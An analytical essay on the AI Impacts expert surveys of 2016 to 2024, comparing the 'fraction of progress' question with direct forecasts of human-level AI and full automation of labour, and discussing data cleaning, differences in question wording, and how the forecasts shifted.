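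Some of the 2016 direct forecasts are now old enough to check. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) looked at the survey's narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or folding laundry. He judged that the experts had expected nine of them to be feasible by early 2023, and that ten were. The experts' Brier score, the average squared error of their probabilities, was 0.19. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or sooner would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

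The experts did much worse on some harder tasks. They expected it to take about 43 years, until 2059, for AI to routinely prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but AI was proving theorems of that standard by 2026. The same researchers who made good forecasts about tasks a few years away were evidently not reliable about tasks they thought were decades away, and both HLMI and the typical answer to the fraction question fall in that range.

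## The 2022 survey: the question repeated beside direct forecasts

AI Impacts asked the fraction question again in 2022, six years after its first large survey, but does not appear to have published the answers. They could help show whether the implied times reflect progress in AI or just respondents' habit of answering "a bit over a tenth".

AI Impacts randomly divided researchers who had published papers at the 2021 ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) conferences between its own survey and one that another group was running. It contacted about 4,271 people, and 738 of them (17 percent) responded between June 12 and August 3, though some answered only in part. Only a random subset of respondents saw the fraction question. If the same share answered it as in 2016, when 111 people did, about 230 people answered it in 2022.

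AI Impacts left the answers to the fraction-of-progress question out of its results page, although the page links to an anonymized dataset. Grace and colleagues restate several of the 2022 results in their paper on the 2023 survey, but not this one, even in the appendices. Until someone tabulates the dataset, there is no median fraction or implied time to quote for 2022. The implied time of 36 years comes from the 2016 survey and is easy to confuse with the 2022 direct forecast for HLMI, which is 36.6 years.

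### What a calculation would need

The calculation needs only two columns of data, the years each person had worked in their area and the percentage of the distance covered. Two more items in AI Impacts' questionnaire, the name of the area and the half in which progress was faster, would allow the same breakdowns as in 2016. The arithmetic is trivial, but whoever does it would have to make several choices about cleaning the data:

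- The question asks "What fraction of the distance", but the answer box has a percent sign after it. An entry of 0.2 could therefore mean 20 percent or 0.2 percent. For someone with ten years in an area, the first implies 40 more years and the second 4,990.
- Some people may have entered the year they started instead of the number of years worked. In 2023 a few respondents made a similar mistake in their forecasts, writing 2033 instead of 10, and Grace and colleagues converted these answers.
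- Bergal excluded answers of 100 percent or more in 2016, so a comparable figure for 2022 would have to do the same. Answers of zero can stay in, because a median depends only on the order of the answers. Grace and colleagues handled "never" this way in 2023, by entering 100 million years.
- AI Impacts ignored some direct forecasts that were logically impossible, such as probabilities that fell as the years went by. An analyst would have to decide whether to trust the same people's answers to the fraction question.

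Comparing each person's implied time with their own direct forecast would also be useful, because it would show whether the two kinds of answer are related. The medians can't show this, since they can match, as they did in 2016, even if the people who report slow progress are no more likely than others to expect a late date. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2022 aggregates use 461 people's forecasts for HLMI and 202 people's for FAOL. If AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, about 145 of the 230 people also forecast HLMI, and about 60 forecast FAOL.

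The survey also made it possible to test whether people's percentages rise over time. Those who had taken part in 2016 received the same questions again, because AI Impacts wanted to compare the same researchers' answers across years. The typical newcomer of 2016 had spent four years in an area and would have answered 12.5 percent. At a steady pace, this person should answer 31 percent in 2022. If they answered 13 percent instead, their implied date would move from 2044 to 2089, most likely because they always give about the same number. At a 17 percent response rate, only about 20 of the 111 people from 2016 would have answered twice, and the anonymized file may not link their answers. Still, 20 such pairs would be more useful for this test than a much larger number of single answers.

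### Direct forecasts a century apart

The aggregate forecast in 2022 gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of existing by 2059. Grace and colleagues later restated this as 2060, after small changes to the code and the data cleaning. AI Impacts had not yet analysed the FAOL answers when it published its results, and it warned that they would probably be later. They turned out to be more than a century later:

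| Aggregate forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

AI Impacts reported in 2022 that the expected wait for HLMI had shortened by about eight years since 2016. Most of that was due to the passage of time, since the expected date had hardly moved.

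The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much smaller at the 10 percent level, at 21 years in 2022. Respondents to the two questions therefore differed less about how soon full automation might be possible than about how long it could take.

Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap. The HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but the FAOL question does not. Before forecasting FAOL, people consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, which may draw their attention to the difficulties of automation. They may also think more about physical work, or forecast when employers will adopt the machines despite being told to ignore adoption.

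If thinking about concrete cases were enough to make forecasts later, the fraction question should also produce late dates, because it is about work the respondent knows in detail. In 2016 it did not, at least for the sample as a whole, whose implied time matched the HLMI forecast. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the lower bar in the fraction question could have offset the effect.

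In 2023, respondents most often chose computer and mathematical work as the last occupation to be automated, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. AI researchers evidently thought that jobs like their own would be among the hardest to automate. Three years later AI was proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, so close knowledge of the work seems to have made them too pessimistic about AI progress. The same bias could affect their answers to the fraction question, although that question concerns the tasks an area studies, such as translation, rather than its researchers' work.

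*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses the 2023 gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts as its example of how much wording can affect a survey. But it describes HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...", which is a much lower bar than the one in the definition ESPAI respondents read. A long wait between HLMI and FAOL would be reasonable under the review's description, but it is much harder to explain under the actual definition.

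Even for HLMI alone, the form of the question changes the forecast a lot. In 2023, forecasts from people who gave a year for each of three probabilities reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI in 17 years, while forecasts from people who gave a probability for each of three years took 34 years to reach it. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

The direct forecasts are therefore a poor standard for judging implied times. The table below gives the answers to the fraction question that would exactly match the 2022 forecasts of 37 years until HLMI and 142 years until FAOL.

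| Years worked in the area | Answer that matches HLMI | Answer that matches FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 3% |
| 10 | 21% | 7% |
| 20 | 35% | 12% |

A respondent with ten years' experience could match one forecast by answering 21 percent or the other by answering 7 percent, and both answers are believable for a field that has made some progress and has far to go. A match with the HLMI forecast in the 2022 data would also prove little. If the typical respondent had five years' experience, as in 2023, and everyone answered 13 percent out of habit, the median implied time would be 33 years, close to the HLMI forecast by coincidence.

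A fair comparison should also use the median of people's 50 percent dates rather than the aggregate forecast. To produce the aggregate, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski points out that both steps require judgement calls. Calculating the implied time requires neither step, which is one advantage of the fraction question.

### Experience and the date of HLMI

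In an online discussion of the 2022 results, a reader plotted researchers' HLMI forecasts against their years in the field and found little or no correlation. The trend line rose slightly, so the more experienced researchers expected a somewhat longer wait. If people expected human-level AI to arrive soon after they retire, as a popular theory holds, those closest to retirement should give the shortest waits.

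The plot seems to contain few people at each level of experience. Another participant noticed about ten respondents with seven years in AI and only one with eight. This is probably because the survey recorded experience in the same block as the fraction question, which would limit the plot to people who saw both that block and the HLMI question. A sample of about 150 could easily miss a modest effect, but Grace and colleagues also found no significant effect of time in the field on HLMI forecasts in the much larger 2023 survey.

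This doesn't conflict with the 2016 experience effect, which appeared in the fraction question but not in direct forecasts. The samples also differ, so the 2022 plot can't show whether that effect has shrunk or grown. The dataset could, because it has both the years and the percentages.

Senior researchers were again less likely to respond in 2023. Those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. As in 2016, their lower response rate should hardly change the HLMI date but probably makes the implied time too short.

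### What respondents thought drove progress

Another block in the 2022 survey bears on the assumption that AI will keep its past pace. It asked people to imagine that some input to AI research had grown more slowly, and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. AI Impacts reports these medians:

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Cost of computing hardware fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
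| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 25% |

If the typical respondent was right about hardware, implied times depend heavily on the price of computing continuing to fall. A slowdown like the one in the question would cut progress to 40 percent of its earlier pace, so an implied time of 40 years would become 100. This supports part of Xu's objection to Hanson, that a percentage of progress per year leaves out the growth in inputs behind it. It also weakens the idea that implied times are simply too long because they ignore acceleration, since inputs must keep growing just to maintain the old average pace.

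These estimates are rough. When Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023, suspiciously many people answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some had misunderstood them. The losses add up to far more than 100 percent. They needn't sum to any particular total, because more funding, for example, pays for more hardware and more researchers.

Many respondents also doubted that the pace would stay constant once AI did most research, so for them a projection at the old pace would make sense only until then. The survey presented an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and 54% of respondents gave it at least about an even chance of being broadly correct.

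### The 2023 and 2024 surveys

In October 2023 AI Impacts ran the survey again, widened it from two publication venues to six, and received 2,778 responses. The questions were nearly identical to those of 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the fraction question was probably still included. Grace and colleagues report how long people had typically worked in their area and whether progress was accelerating, but not how far the areas had come.

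In the direct forecasts, the 50 percent date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the one for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The wider sample doesn't seem to explain these changes, because people who had published at the two original conferences held very similar views to the other respondents. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 since the previous survey is a more likely cause.

Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date moved by only one year. Among occupations, the striking change was in AI research. With extreme answers trimmed, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put its automation about 22 years earlier than in 2022, but they hardly changed their forecast for truck driving.

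Dates implied by the fraction question would change much more slowly in response to news like this. Suppose a researcher with five years in an area answered 12 percent in 2022, which implies human level in about 2059. A year later, at the same pace, the answer would be 14 percent and the date would be unchanged. To bring the date forward to 2047, the researcher would have to answer 20 percent, meaning that the area had progressed more than three times as fast in the past year as in the previous five. This slowness is useful if 2023 was a passing wave of excitement, as Hanson would have expected, but if the advances really did bring human-level AI closer, the implied dates will be too late for years afterwards.

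Progress since then favours the second view. In 2023 respondents still expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and it did so within three. So the direct forecasts of 2023 moved in the right direction, but on at least some tasks they should have moved much further.

The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. The full title of AI Impacts' summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that the direct forecasts moved earlier again, but AI Impacts' overview of the series gives no dates for HLMI or FAOL. The 2024 survey probably also included the fraction question. AI Impacts lists no survey after 2024, so the series contains no forecasts from researchers who had seen the advances of 2025 and 2026.
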